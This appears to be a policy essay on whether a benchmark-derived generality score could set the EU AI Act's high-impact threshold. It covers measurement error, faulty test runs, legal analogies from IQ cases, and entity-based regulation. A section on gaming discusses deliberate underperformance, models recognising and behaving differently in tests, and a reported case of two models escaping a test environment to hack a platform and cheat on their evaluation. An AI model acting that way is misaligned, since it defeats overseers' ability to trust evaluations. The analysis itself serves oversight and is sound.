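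Llama 3.1 405B used about five times as much compute as Qwen2.5-72B but has a lower PC1 score. The Act's current presumption covers Llama and not Qwen, while a PC1 threshold at GPT-4o would cover Qwen and not Llama. South Korea, unlike the EU, would exclude Llama because its compute is below the Korean threshold of 10²⁶. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), that threshold is one of three conditions a model must meet, along with tests of whether it is state of the art and how severe its effects could be.

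Part of the comparison is circular, because Epoch AI inferred the compute of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro from their benchmark scores. The developers had not published it. On models with known compute, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It gave 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Qwen2.5-72B, about twice the true figure, which put the model above the threshold when it is actually below. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, both estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could easily be below the threshold too.

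Llama's low score is also doubtful, because it depends heavily on the 35.9% result on GPQA-diamond. DeepSeek-AI tested the same model on the same benchmark and got 51.1%, slightly above its results for GPT-4o (49.9%) and Qwen (49.0%). Putting DeepSeek-AI's results for GPQA-diamond and MMLU-Pro into the formula changes the scores as follows.

| Model | Score in the study | Score with DeepSeek-AI's results |
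|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.83 | 1.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.52 | 1.02 |

Llama still scores below GPT-4o, but most of the gap disappears. Meta also reports 89.0% for Llama on HumanEval, compared with 82.9% in the study, while its figure for GPT-4o matches the study's. With that result as well, Llama would score 1.14 and practically tie with GPT-4o. If a regulator had set the threshold at 0.99 and then accepted another tester's results, Llama would have crossed it.

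The contrast between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 is much more reliable. DeepSeek-V3 used less than a tenth of Llama's compute but scores far higher with either set of results. This is a strong argument for using a capability score, since it identifies a model that a compute threshold misses.

The case of o1-mini is less clear. It scores 0.75 above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nearly all of this lead comes from MATH level 5, where it got 88.0% and Sonnet got 56.6%. Sonnet did better on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. A basket with more tests of knowledge or writing might well have put Sonnet ahead.

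### The failed test runs

Hobbhahn and colleagues state that their example has many known failures. The clearest is DeepSeek-R1, which ranked 31st of 33 because of the token limit mentioned at the start. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers' paper on the model, reports 84.0% on MMLU-Pro, where the study has 49.9%, and 71.5% on GPQA-diamond, where the study has 7.1%.

The developers give no result for MATH level 5, but R1 solved 97.3% of MATH-500, a set of problems from the same benchmark. If R1 only matched GPT-4o's mathematics and programming scores, which is surely an underestimate for mathematics, its PC1 score would rise from −2.66 to 2.15, placing it fourth. But in the study's staged procedure, R1's evaluation would have stopped at the first step, because 49.9% is below the minimum for MMLU-Pro. A provider that wanted to avoid the law's duties could have submitted this result without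 fabricating anything.

The study's proposed testing rules may not prevent a repeat. Providers would have to let the model reason step by step, give it no worked examples and average three runs on most benchmarks, but the rules set no minimum for how many tokens the model is allowed. R1's developers allowed it up to 32,768 tokens per answer in the first stage of reinforcement learning, so a limit that is high enough for an ordinary chat model may be much too low for a reasoning model.

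R1 is probably not the only failure. All six models at the bottom of the table have at least one implausible score.

| Model | Rank | Suspicious result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | 73.3% on MATH level 5, but 8.3% on MMLU-Pro |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 10.6% on GPQA-diamond; Meta reports 32.8% on GPQA |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30 | 22.0% on HumanEval; Meta reports 54.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 7.1% on GPQA-diamond; its developers report 71.5% |
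| QwQ-32B-Preview | 32 | under 3% on three benchmarks, but 80.5% on HumanEval |
| Llama 2 13B | 33 | exactly 0% on three benchmarks |

QwQ scored 1.5% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing would score about 25%, which suggests that it usually gave no readable answer. QwQ is a reasoning model like R1 and may have had the same problem with the token limit. The two Llama 2 models both have 39.3%, which is also the average of the other 31 models, so these are probably two of the missing scores that the researchers filled in. According to the labels in the table, all six models ran through the same hosting service, Together. So did Llama 3.1 405B, which is another reason to doubt its GPQA-diamond score.

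These rows also affect the other models' scores, because PCA sets the weights from the whole table. Rerunning the PCA on the other 27 models raises PC1's share of the variance from 69% to about 81% and lowers PC2's from 18% to about 9%. The general factor in these benchmarks is therefore probably stronger than the study reports, and much of the apparent second component came from failed tests.

Removing the six rows changes HumanEval's weight the most, from the lowest in the formula to the highest. Four of the six models scored under 23% on HumanEval, which greatly widened the spread of scores and so reduced how much each percentage point counted. Without those rows, GPT-4o's lead in programming counts for more, and Qwen2.5-72B falls below GPT-4o. Qwen would lose its "high-impact" status because of errors in testing six other models, even though its own scores and GPT-4o's stayed the same.

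### What the robustness tests measure

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when they added random noise to the scores, removed benchmarks or removed models. They measured the change with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

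| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 10 points | 0.82 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| Five models removed (average of 100 random draws) | 0.997 |
| Twenty models removed | 0.98 |
| Thirty models removed | 0.81 |

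For the largest noise the study prints both 0.72 and 0.82, but only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of pairs among 33 models.

These high values support the claim that the broad order of the models doesn't depend on one benchmark or a few models. But a legal threshold divides the models into two groups, and tau doesn't measure how many models change groups. Thirty-three models form 528 pairs, so the tau of 0.913 after removing MMLU-Pro means that 23 pairs changed order. A model crosses the threshold only if it changed order with GPT-4o, so anywhere from 0 to 23 models could change legal status, depending on how many of those pairs include GPT-4o.

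The study doesn't count the models that change sides of the threshold, but its table allows a rough count. The last column below uses a plain average of the three remaining benchmarks instead of a new PC1.

| Benchmark removed | Kendall's tau | Pairs reversed | Models that change sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.913 | 23 | Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini move above GPT-4o |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.928 | 19 | Mistral Large 2 moves above |
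| MATH level 5 | 0.920 | 21 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B move below |
| HumanEval | 0.932 | 18 | Mistral Large 2 moves above |

One or two changes in status among 33 models is a good result for a research ranking but more of a problem for a regulator, because each change would impose the Act's heavier duties on a company or lift them. The tau values also don't show which removals change the status of the most models. Removing MATH level 5 reverses fewer pairs than removing MMLU-Pro, but it changes the status of just as many models.

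The noise test has a different weakness, because its noise may not resemble the errors in real benchmark scores. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider their noise large, and likely much larger than the effect of giving a model a few worked examples, but Llama 3.1 405B's two results on GPQA-diamond differ by 15 points and R1's by 64. Random noise also raises some scores and lowers others, whereas a token limit that is too low reduces reasoning models' scores in particular, on several benchmarks at once.

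The model-removal tests dropped models at random, so most draws left several of the six faulty rows in the table. Removing exactly those six is a more informative test, and it changes Qwen's status.

### What the researchers claim and concede

Hobbhahn and colleagues call their method one of the most practical ways to find out whether a model has high-impact capabilities, since developers usually run the kind of benchmarks it uses anyway. They also argue that it may be more robust than a compute threshold, because benchmark scores, unlike a count of operations, reflect the quality of the training data. DeepSeek-V3 is a good example in favour of this argument.

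They also claim that model rankings tend to carry over from one benchmark to another, so the underlying capability is fairly independent of the benchmarks used to measure it. Their source is a 2024 paper by Salaudeen and Hardt that compares rankings on image-recognition datasets. The correlations between language-model benchmarks described earlier are better evidence, and they suggest that rankings are similar across benchmarks but not identical.

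The researchers conclude that the method is "clearly sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes". But in the annex on the robustness tests, they call the analysis preliminary, acknowledge known issues, and say that a more rigorous analysis is needed. The annex's description fits the evidence better. Nobody could responsibly apply the published formula to a real company, and the researchers don't suggest doing so.

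They also concede that they have not fully shown what PC1 means, which would take a more detailed study of what happens when parts of the method are removed. The score can be only as general as the benchmarks and models used to compute it, and both change quickly. They therefore recommend updating the benchmarks and threshold every six months, and writing any policy so that a regulator can replace the whole method when a better one appears.

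## Measurement error and the legal weight a score can bear

A test result can be wrong by chance even if the benchmarks are up to date and the tester has made no mistakes. A model that scores just below a legal threshold may be weaker than the reference model, or the test may by chance have included slightly more questions that it gets wrong. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that error-free measurement would give. A law can rely heavily on a score only if that distance is small compared with the gaps between models near the threshold, or if the law provides another way to decide doubtful cases.

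### What a confidence interval covers

| Source of error | Example | Covered by an ordinary confidence interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions drawn | Another 198 science questions would suit the model better | Yes |
| Run-to-run variation | The model answers the same question differently the next time | Yes |
| Elicitation | A token limit cuts off the model's answers | No |
| Estimated weights | A different set of models gives programming more weight | No |
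| Choice of benchmarks | A translation test replaces a mathematics test | No |

An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly in one run, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula does not account for mistakes in the prompt, token limit, weights or benchmarks, so any such mistake can put the true value far outside the interval.

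The first two sources of error are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Suppose a model always gets 20% of the 198 GPQA-diamond questions right, always gets 36% wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 44% right. Its expected score is 42%, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for one run. Averaging three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, cuts the standard error to 2.9 points. Even an unlimited number of runs would leave it at 2.6 points, because the model would still have answered only those 198 questions.

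A law could make the 2.6 points irrelevant by defining capability as performance on exactly those questions. The result would then be more repeatable, but no better as evidence of how the model handles other questions.

### Mistral Large 2 and the GPT-4o threshold

In the JRC study's example, Mistral Large 2 scored 0.942, just below the threshold of 0.993 set by GPT-4o. On GPQA-diamond it got 83 questions right and GPT-4o got 87. Each GPQA question is worth about 0.0165 in the combined score, so Mistral Large 2 would have needed at least four more right answers on that test to pass the threshold.

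To find the standard error of the combined score, one multiplies each benchmark's standard error by its weight in the formula, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

| Benchmark | Questions | Mistral Large 2's score | Standard error (points) | Standard error × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 69.7% | 0.4 | 0.011 |
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 41.9% | 3.5 | 0.115 |
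| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 55.6% | 1.4 | 0.031 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 86.6% | 2.7 | 0.053 |
| **Combined score** | | | | **0.13** |

The calculation assumes that each full public benchmark was run once and that its questions are a random sample of similar questions. The GPQA-diamond and HumanEval scores are consistent with a single full run, since they correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 198 and 164. If the researchers ran only part of the two larger benchmarks, the error would be somewhat larger.

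Mistral Large 2 scored 0.942, which is 0.051, or about 0.4 standard errors, below the threshold. If that is its true score, a new sample of questions would put it over the threshold about 35% of the time. If Qwen2.5-72B's score of 1.108 is its true score, it would fall below the threshold just under 20% of the time. The first test contained error too, so the chance that a second test would put the model on the other side of the threshold is higher, at about 39% for Mistral Large 2 and 27% for Qwen.

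GPT-4o would miss its own threshold about half the time. A regulator could avoid this by retesting the reference model on the same fresh questions as the new model. Some of the error would then cancel, because questions that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. If the two models' results on individual questions correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.13, compared with 0.18 if they were uncorrelated.

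Question sampling is a minor problem for the table as a whole. It accounts for less than 1% of the variance in the 33 models' scores and would, on average, misclassify fewer than one of the 32 models other than GPT-4o. A measure can therefore be extremely reliable by the usual statistical standard and still do little better than chance at classifying the one company's model that is near the threshold.

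The agentic tests in the proposed basket would add much more error. If a model solves half of a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Verified, its score has a standard error of seven percentage points, twice the figure for GPQA-diamond.

### Errors outside the interval

The mildest noise in Hobbhahn and colleagues' robustness tests, 2.5 percentage points on every benchmark, produces a standard error of 0.13 in the combined score, the same as question sampling alone produces.

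Elicitation can change a model's score by far more than the standard error. The two results for Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA-diamond differ by 15 points, which moves its combined score by 0.50, or nearly four standard errors. The ranking also depends on the weights, since removing six faulty rows from the table put Qwen below GPT-4o.

The effect of benchmark choice is harder to estimate with only four benchmarks. Mistral Large 2 trails GPT-4o on three of them and leads by eight points on MATH level 5. If the four were drawn at random from a large pool of suitable benchmarks, the 0.05 gap between the two models would have a standard error of about 0.26. Benchmarks are not chosen at random, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that an interval based on question counts leaves out most of the uncertainty about which model is more capable.

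### Which mistake is worse

If wrongly including a model does harm I and wrongly excluding one does harm E, a regulator should include a model when the chance that its true score reaches the threshold is greater than I/(I + E). With a standard error of 0.13 and no other information about the model, the cut-off for the measured score moves as follows.

| Relative cost | Chance required | Cut-off | Mistral Large 2 (0.942) | Qwen2.5-72B (1.108) |
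|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong exclusion nine times worse | 10% | 0.83 | included | included |
| Wrong exclusion four times worse | 20% | 0.88 | included | included |
| Equal | 50% | 0.99 | excluded | included |
| Wrong inclusion four times worse | 80% | 1.10 | excluded | included |
| Wrong inclusion nine times worse | 90% | 1.16 | excluded | excluded |

The table gives all wrong exclusions equal weight, but some do more harm than others. A model 0.05 above the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one 0.05 below it, so misclassifying Mistral Large 2 would mainly be unfair to Mistral or its competitors. Excluding DeepSeek-R1 because of a low token limit would be much worse for the public, since one of the strongest models of its time would be exempt from the heavier duties. A regulator with limited money should therefore probably fund checks on elicitation before more questions.

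### Retesting doubtful cases

The regulator could replace the single cut-off with a grey zone extending about two standard errors on either side of the threshold. Models above 1.24 would qualify, models below 0.74 would not, and the rest would take another test. In the JRC table, this zone contains Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini. Amazon's Nova Pro, at 0.739, falls just below it. Mistakes would be rare at the zone's edges, because a model at 0.74 has only about a 3% chance of a true score above 0.993.

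Averaging two tests with different questions reduces the standard error from 0.13 to 0.09. GPT-4o mini's chance of misclassification then falls from about 7% to 2%, but Mistral Large 2's falls only from 35% to 29%. Getting Mistral Large 2's chance down to 5% would take about 18 full tests. Quadrupling the number of GPQA-diamond questions would be more efficient, since that alone would reduce the standard error to 0.085, but these questions are hard to write.

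All the results have to count. If a provider could run five tests and submit the lowest score, a model with Qwen's true score would have about a two-in-three chance of scoring below the threshold at least once, even if nobody tried to make it underperform.

If a model's score is still close to the legal threshold after retesting, classifying the model requires a default rule or another kind of evidence. American courts have dealt with this problem for human test scores.

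### IQ scores and the death penalty

In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids executing people with intellectual disability, but left states to develop ways of identifying them. Florida required an IQ score of 70 or below before a prisoner could present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Lee Hall's admissible scores ranged from 71 to 80.

In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Florida's rule was unconstitutional. The majority treated an IQ score of 71 as a range from 66 to 76, with 95% confidence, and objected that Florida used a scientific measurement while ignoring its known imprecision. The ruling left the figure of 70 in place but required that prisoners whose scores fall within the test's margin of error be allowed to present other evidence, such as difficulty coping with daily life.

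Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the four dissenters, argued that this confused the burden of proof. States may require a prisoner to show that disability is more likely than not. With a standard error of 2, someone who scores 72 has about a 17% chance of a true IQ of 70 or below, and someone who scores 74 about a 2.5% chance. Alito objected that such small chances could now satisfy the requirement of low intellectual functioning.

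The arithmetic is the same as for Mistral Large 2's 35%, but a small chance can justify hearing more evidence without being enough to win the case. If executing the wrong person is much worse than holding a longer hearing, the cut-off for a hearing should be generous.

Alito also pointed out that Florida let prisoners submit several scores, which is another way to reduce error. The majority replied that a flawed test, or one given in the same flawed way each time, can produce the same wrong score repeatedly. For the same reason, running a model many times with the same inadequate token limit doesn't correct the error caused by the limit.

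The question of how to combine several IQ scores reached the U.S. Supreme Court again in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026). Joseph Clifton Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The trial judge called it a close case, also considered Smith's school records and daily functioning, and found him intellectually disabled. On 21 May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal as one it should not have accepted. The vote was five to four, according to News From The States' *U.S. Supreme Court upholds ruling sparing Alabama death row inmate from execution* (2026). The lower courts' decision therefore stands and Smith cannot be executed, but the Court set no rule for multiple scores.

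The separate opinions show how much such a rule would have to settle. Alito described three acceptable methods: a composite score, the median, or an expert's judgement of where the scores cluster. Justice Sonia Sotomayor answered that no expert in the case had combined the scores in any of these ways, and that both sides agreed no single method was required. She defended weighing the scores together with the other evidence.

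Smith's median score is 74, his average is 74.6 and his highest is 78. If the tests correlate with one another at 0.85, a composite would be about 73, lower than the average, because low scores on five tests are rarer in the population than a low score on one. Subtracting the standard error of 3 from his lowest score gives 69, the only one of these figures below 70. Alito called it indefensible to decide the case on that figure, which is clearly the least plausible of these estimates of Smith's IQ.

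Alito also argued that higher scores deserve more weight, since anxiety, illness or lack of effort can lower a score while nothing can make a person seem more intelligent than they are. But the majority in *Hall* listed practice and lucky guesses among the causes of error, both of which can raise a score. For AI models, Alito's argument supports trusting the developers' results for DeepSeek-R1 over those from a run in which the model kept running out of tokens, but the argument fails if a model saw the questions during training.

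### Where the comparison fails

An execution is irreversible and engages a constitutional right. A company wrongly classified under the AI Act faces extra costs, which might justify a less generous hearing. But wrongly excluding a dangerous model could harm many people who had no part in the proceedings.

The legal concepts also differ. Intellectual disability requires problems with everyday functioning as well as low intellectual functioning, so a court has a second kind of evidence to consider, whereas the definition of high-impact capabilities refers only to capabilities. The standard for high-impact capabilities also changes with the most advanced models, while an IQ of 70 is defined as about two standard deviations below the average of a human population.

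IQ tests have published standard errors based on large samples, and a person can take only a limited number before practice affects the results. A tester can run an unchanged model thousands of times, so random error is much easier to reduce for models. But no established figure exists for how much a new model's score might rise with better prompts, more tokens or different tools.

### A score as sole trigger or rebuttable presumption

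Under a sole trigger, a score above the threshold would settle a model's status. Providers could check the result themselves, and similar scores would get similar treatment regardless of provider. Alito defended Florida's rule partly by arguing that subjective judgements of daily functioning would make the death penalty less consistent. For AI, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop a dynamic definition of frontier models based on capabilities relevant to the risks, though it does not ask for a single benchmark score.

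Certainty is also the main advantage of a compute threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that a high compute threshold automatically exempts smaller developers. A benchmark score identifies some capable models that compute misses, but if it were the only trigger, Mistral Large 2's provider would get a definite answer that a different set of questions might well reverse.

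A rebuttable presumption keeps the numerical line but lets the provider contest the result. The EU already uses compute this way. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revised compute threshold with a rebuttal mechanism. Their reasoning applies at least as well to a noisier measure such as a generality score. The IQ cases also offer a precedent, since Alito noted that Arkansas and Nebraska apply a rebuttable presumption of intellectual disability below a certain score.

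The presumption also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which knows most about the model and can run further tests. Qwen's provider, for example, could contest a score just above the threshold. But this corrects only scores that are too high, because no provider would contest one that was too low. DeepSeek-R1's faulty −2.66 would not have created a presumption, so the Commission would still need to check low scores and use its power to designate models itself.

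### A score as evidence in rebuttal

Benchmark scores can already play a third role, as evidence against the compute presumption. Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider argue that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so evidence of weaker capabilities is relevant. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists benchmark results and scaling laws as examples of suitable evidence. Article 52(3), as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to reject arguments that are not "sufficiently substantiated".

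This role places fewer demands on the measurement, because compute still provides the early warning and officials can examine how the provider ran each test. But the outcome depends on how convincing the evidence has to be. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the criteria are qualitative, the Commission has broad leeway, and showing that safeguards reduce a model's risk is not enough.

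If the Commission accepted the JRC formula with GPT-4o as the reference model, the result for some models would depend on the standard of proof. Mistral Large 2, with a score of 0.942, would pass if its provider had to show only that the model was more likely than not below the threshold. It would fail if the provider had to show this with 95% confidence, which would require a score below about 0.78. The choice of tester would matter more than the standard of proof for Llama 3.1 405B, which would meet both standards with the study's score of 0.52 and neither with the score of 1.02 from DeepSeek-AI's tests.

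A score used only in rebuttal can remove models that the compute threshold covers unnecessarily, but it cannot add models that the threshold misses. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with well under 10²⁵ FLOP, so its provider would have had no presumption to rebut and no reason to submit a score.

### A score as one indicator among several

The Commission can also weigh a score alongside other indicators when it designates a model under Annex XIII. This helps when a measure has several unknown errors, because a suspicious benchmark result can be compared with the model's training data, its other evaluations and the way people use it. Sotomayor uses the same reasoning to defend considering all the evidence about Smith. Extra indicators help most when their errors are unrelated. Five benchmarks run with the same faulty token limit would be much weaker evidence than one well-run benchmark and an independent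 expert assessment.

Case-by-case judgement is unpredictable. Alito warned that without clearer rules on multiple scores, IQ cases would become battles of experts. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the AI Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. Case-by-case judgement also needs staff, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes the Commission as under-resourced. Designation is therefore more practical for a few difficult models than for every model.

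### Classifying developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) would avoid most of these calculations by regulating large developers. Its sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Ball and Ramakrishnan stress that the figure is only an illustration and that a law could count spending on compute alone.

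They argue that the list of frontier companies changes more slowly than the list of models and is easier for legislators to follow. Some important risks also don't come from any one model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method, employ someone who sabotages its safety systems, or combine two models that are harmless separately. A duty on the developer can cover all of these without anyone having to decide when an updated model counts as a new one.

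Their objection to capability triggers is about incentives as well as accuracy. If finding a dangerous capability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. This is a strong argument against a trigger based on tests for dangerous behaviour, but a weaker one against a score on ordinary benchmarks, which developers run and publish to attract customers. A legal threshold could change that habit too.

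Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two main objections. The first is that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few frontier developers. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to cheaper models from smaller companies. They accept that their approach might then be inadequate by itself, but think the largest developers would still need separate rules.

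A spending threshold also has borderline cases, since accountants can disagree about what counts as research. But auditors can examine invoices and payrolls, while nobody can observe a model's true score. The larger error comes from using spending as a proxy for capability, because an efficient developer could build a leading model for less than the threshold and an inefficient one could spend billions on a mediocre model.

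A legal trigger could also combine several measures. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, covering a developer that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, perhaps with a spending condition. California's SB 53 already combines compute with revenue for its heaviest duties. A benchmark score could replace compute in such a rule, and the spending or revenue condition would exempt small companies whose models scored above the threshold by chance.

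Even the spending trigger depends on generality, because it counts only research aimed at models that can "perform a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company that spent $1 billion on a specialised system could therefore still dispute whether its work was general enough. That dispute would be about the purpose of the research, so a court could look at plans and budgets as well as test scores.

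## Gaming, saturated tests and updating the threshold

Developers publish benchmark results mainly to attract customers, so they want high scores. A legal threshold would give some of them a reason to want lower scores, because a model just below the threshold escapes the heavier duties. The strength of this incentive depends on how far above the threshold the model is.

In the JRC study's example, the threshold was 0.993 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 1.108. The formula's four weights add up to 10.15, so Qwen would have fallen below the threshold if it had scored about 1.1 percentage points lower on every benchmark. The top model, o3-mini, would have had to score about 21 points lower on every benchmark.

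Hobbhahn and colleagues rely partly on reputation to prevent this, since customers may take a low score to mean the model is poor. That argument is convincing for o3-mini, but no customer would notice a difference of one point. Concern for reputation therefore discourages the evasion that would matter most for safety, but does little to discourage it for models near the threshold.

A provider could also report different results to different audiences. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of the best MMLU-Pro results come from elaborate setups, such as showing the model 32 worked examples and taking the best of eight attempts. Their own protocol allows only one run and no worked examples. A provider could advertise a result from an elaborate setup and submit one from the protocol without breaking any rule, so a gap between the two is not evidence of cheating.

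### The proposed safeguards

A provider can get a low score by making the model worse at the tests or by testing a capable model badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would address the first by forbidding training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. They expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations.

They also suggest that the regulator keep some test sets hidden from providers. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard hidden ones, the public ones were probably in its training data. If it does much worse on the public questions, its developer may have trained it to fail them.

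Hidden questions reveal only large differences, though. With 198 public and 198 hidden questions and a score near 50%, the gap between the two results has a standard error of about five points, so only a gap of about ten points would be convincing. But Qwen could have fallen below the threshold by losing just 3.5 points on GPQA-diamond. The questions also may not stay hidden for long, because a provider that hosts the model receives every question the regulator sends.

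*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) describes AI Luminate, a safety test suite that mixes public and private prompts to prevent gaming. But the paper also warns that skilled adversaries may get around any fixed benchmark.

The main safeguard against bad testing is a detailed protocol, perhaps with software that the regulator supplies. For agentic tests, the provider would have to give the model at least a command line, a Python tool and a tool for editing code. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that these tests leave more room for a deliberately poor setup. They don't require the best possible setup, because they only need to compare models. That is reasonable only if a mediocre setup holds all models back equally, but a low token limit does not.

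If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the methods the provider says it used, the regulator's result prevails. This would catch a provider that misreported its procedure, but it would not help if the procedure was inadequate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, would have run out of tokens in the regulator's test too. The rule would be stronger if the regulator could also use better methods of its own.

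### Contamination and models that cheat

Public test questions can end up in training data by accident, because developers collect text from all over the web. This contamination raises a model's score more than it improves the model's performance on new problems. A provider whose model scores just above the threshold could argue that the model had memorised some of the answers, and the regulator might find this hard to disprove.

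Contamination of the reference model has the opposite effect. If GPT-4o had gained five points on GPQA-diamond through contamination, the threshold would have been 0.16 too high and the duties would not have applied to Qwen.

One remedy is to use questions written after the model's training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains that exposure to old flaws might have affected the results, so the company also used two new benchmarks, including a version of ExploitBench for June to August 2026. New questions solve the problem only until they enter training data, and each new set may be harder or easier than the last.

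A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it, even if its developer did not intend this. Exam-style benchmarks are easy to recognise because few users ask a model to choose between ten lettered answers. Hidden questions in the same format would be just as easy to recognise.

Models can also attack the scoring. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment in July 2026 and hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. A multiple-choice test without tools gives a model little opportunity to do this. The two agentic tests in the proposed basket give it more, so a regulator would need to check how a model got its score on them.

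### A scale that ends at 4.90

A model that answered every question on the four benchmarks correctly would get:

2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90

A far more capable successor would also score 4.90. The best models are now close to this maximum. In early 2025, the highest GPQA-diamond score in the JRC table was 71.7%, while Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. The highest MMLU-Pro score was 81.3%, and Tech Jack Solutions reported in May 2026 that the leading models scored between the high 80s and 90%. On the other two benchmarks, o3-mini had already reached 95.2% and 97.0%.

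A model that scored 90% on MMLU-Pro and 96.3% on GPQA-diamond, and kept o3-mini's old scores on the other tests, would get a generality score of 4.35. Future progress could then add at most 0.55, about a quarter of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Hobbhahn and colleagues would retire a benchmark once the three best models scored within one point of the maximum. GPQA-diamond does not meet that condition, since the best score is 3.7 points below the maximum. But Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* states that the company no longer runs the test on new models because performance has saturated, and Epoch AI also calls the benchmark clearly saturated.

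The rule is too strict for a test this small. One point is about two questions, so three wrong answer keys would keep even a perfect model from getting within a point of 100%. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that some of the answer keys are wrong, so they would let the regulator lower the maximum. A simpler criterion would be whether the test still separates the leading models. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's faster and cheaper line, is one point behind GPT-6 Astra. That gap is smaller than the standard error of a single run at this level, which is 1.3 points.

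Saturation therefore tends to make the legal category too broad. As weaker models catch up with the best ones on the old tests, more of them count as matching the most advanced models, even though they remain behind on harder work.

Newer tests can also saturate very quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath as recently as early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra. With updates every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, a test could be too hard to separate the leading models at one review and too easy at the next.

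Good replacements will also cost more. Epoch AI argues that tests made of short, text-only questions that are easy to grade are obsolete, and recommends tests that are longer, harder to grade or involve images. Such tests may well exceed the JRC study's limits on cost and time. But they would cover abilities that matter in law, since the European Commission's preliminary view is that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive when the Commission designates models with systemic risk.

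### Replacing a test without moving the line by accident

Hobbhahn and colleagues say what to update but not how to keep scores comparable. A workable procedure would have five steps:

1. Choose a new test while the old one still separates the leading models.
2. Run a group of shared models on both the old basket and the new one.
3. Recompute the weights.
4. Use the shared models to convert the old threshold to the new scale.
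5. Publish both formulas, the conversion, the date of the change and every model whose status it affects.

Suppose three shared models get these combined scores:

| Model | Old basket | New basket |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Y | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Z | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Here, new score = 0.8 × old score − 1.4, so an old threshold of 1.5 becomes −0.2. If the regulator left the threshold at 1.5, even Z would no longer qualify. The scores fell because the method sets the models' average score to zero, and the new table includes stronger models.

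Real scores would not fit a straight line as neatly. Conversion keeps the threshold in the same place for a typical model but not for every model, because the new basket measures a slightly different mix of abilities. A model unusually good at the newly added skill would gain from the change, and one bad at it would lose.

The shared models also need to have scores far from 0% and 100% on both baskets, as with any method of linking tests. They must remain available for testing, which is easier to guarantee for models with public weights than for models a company can withdraw.

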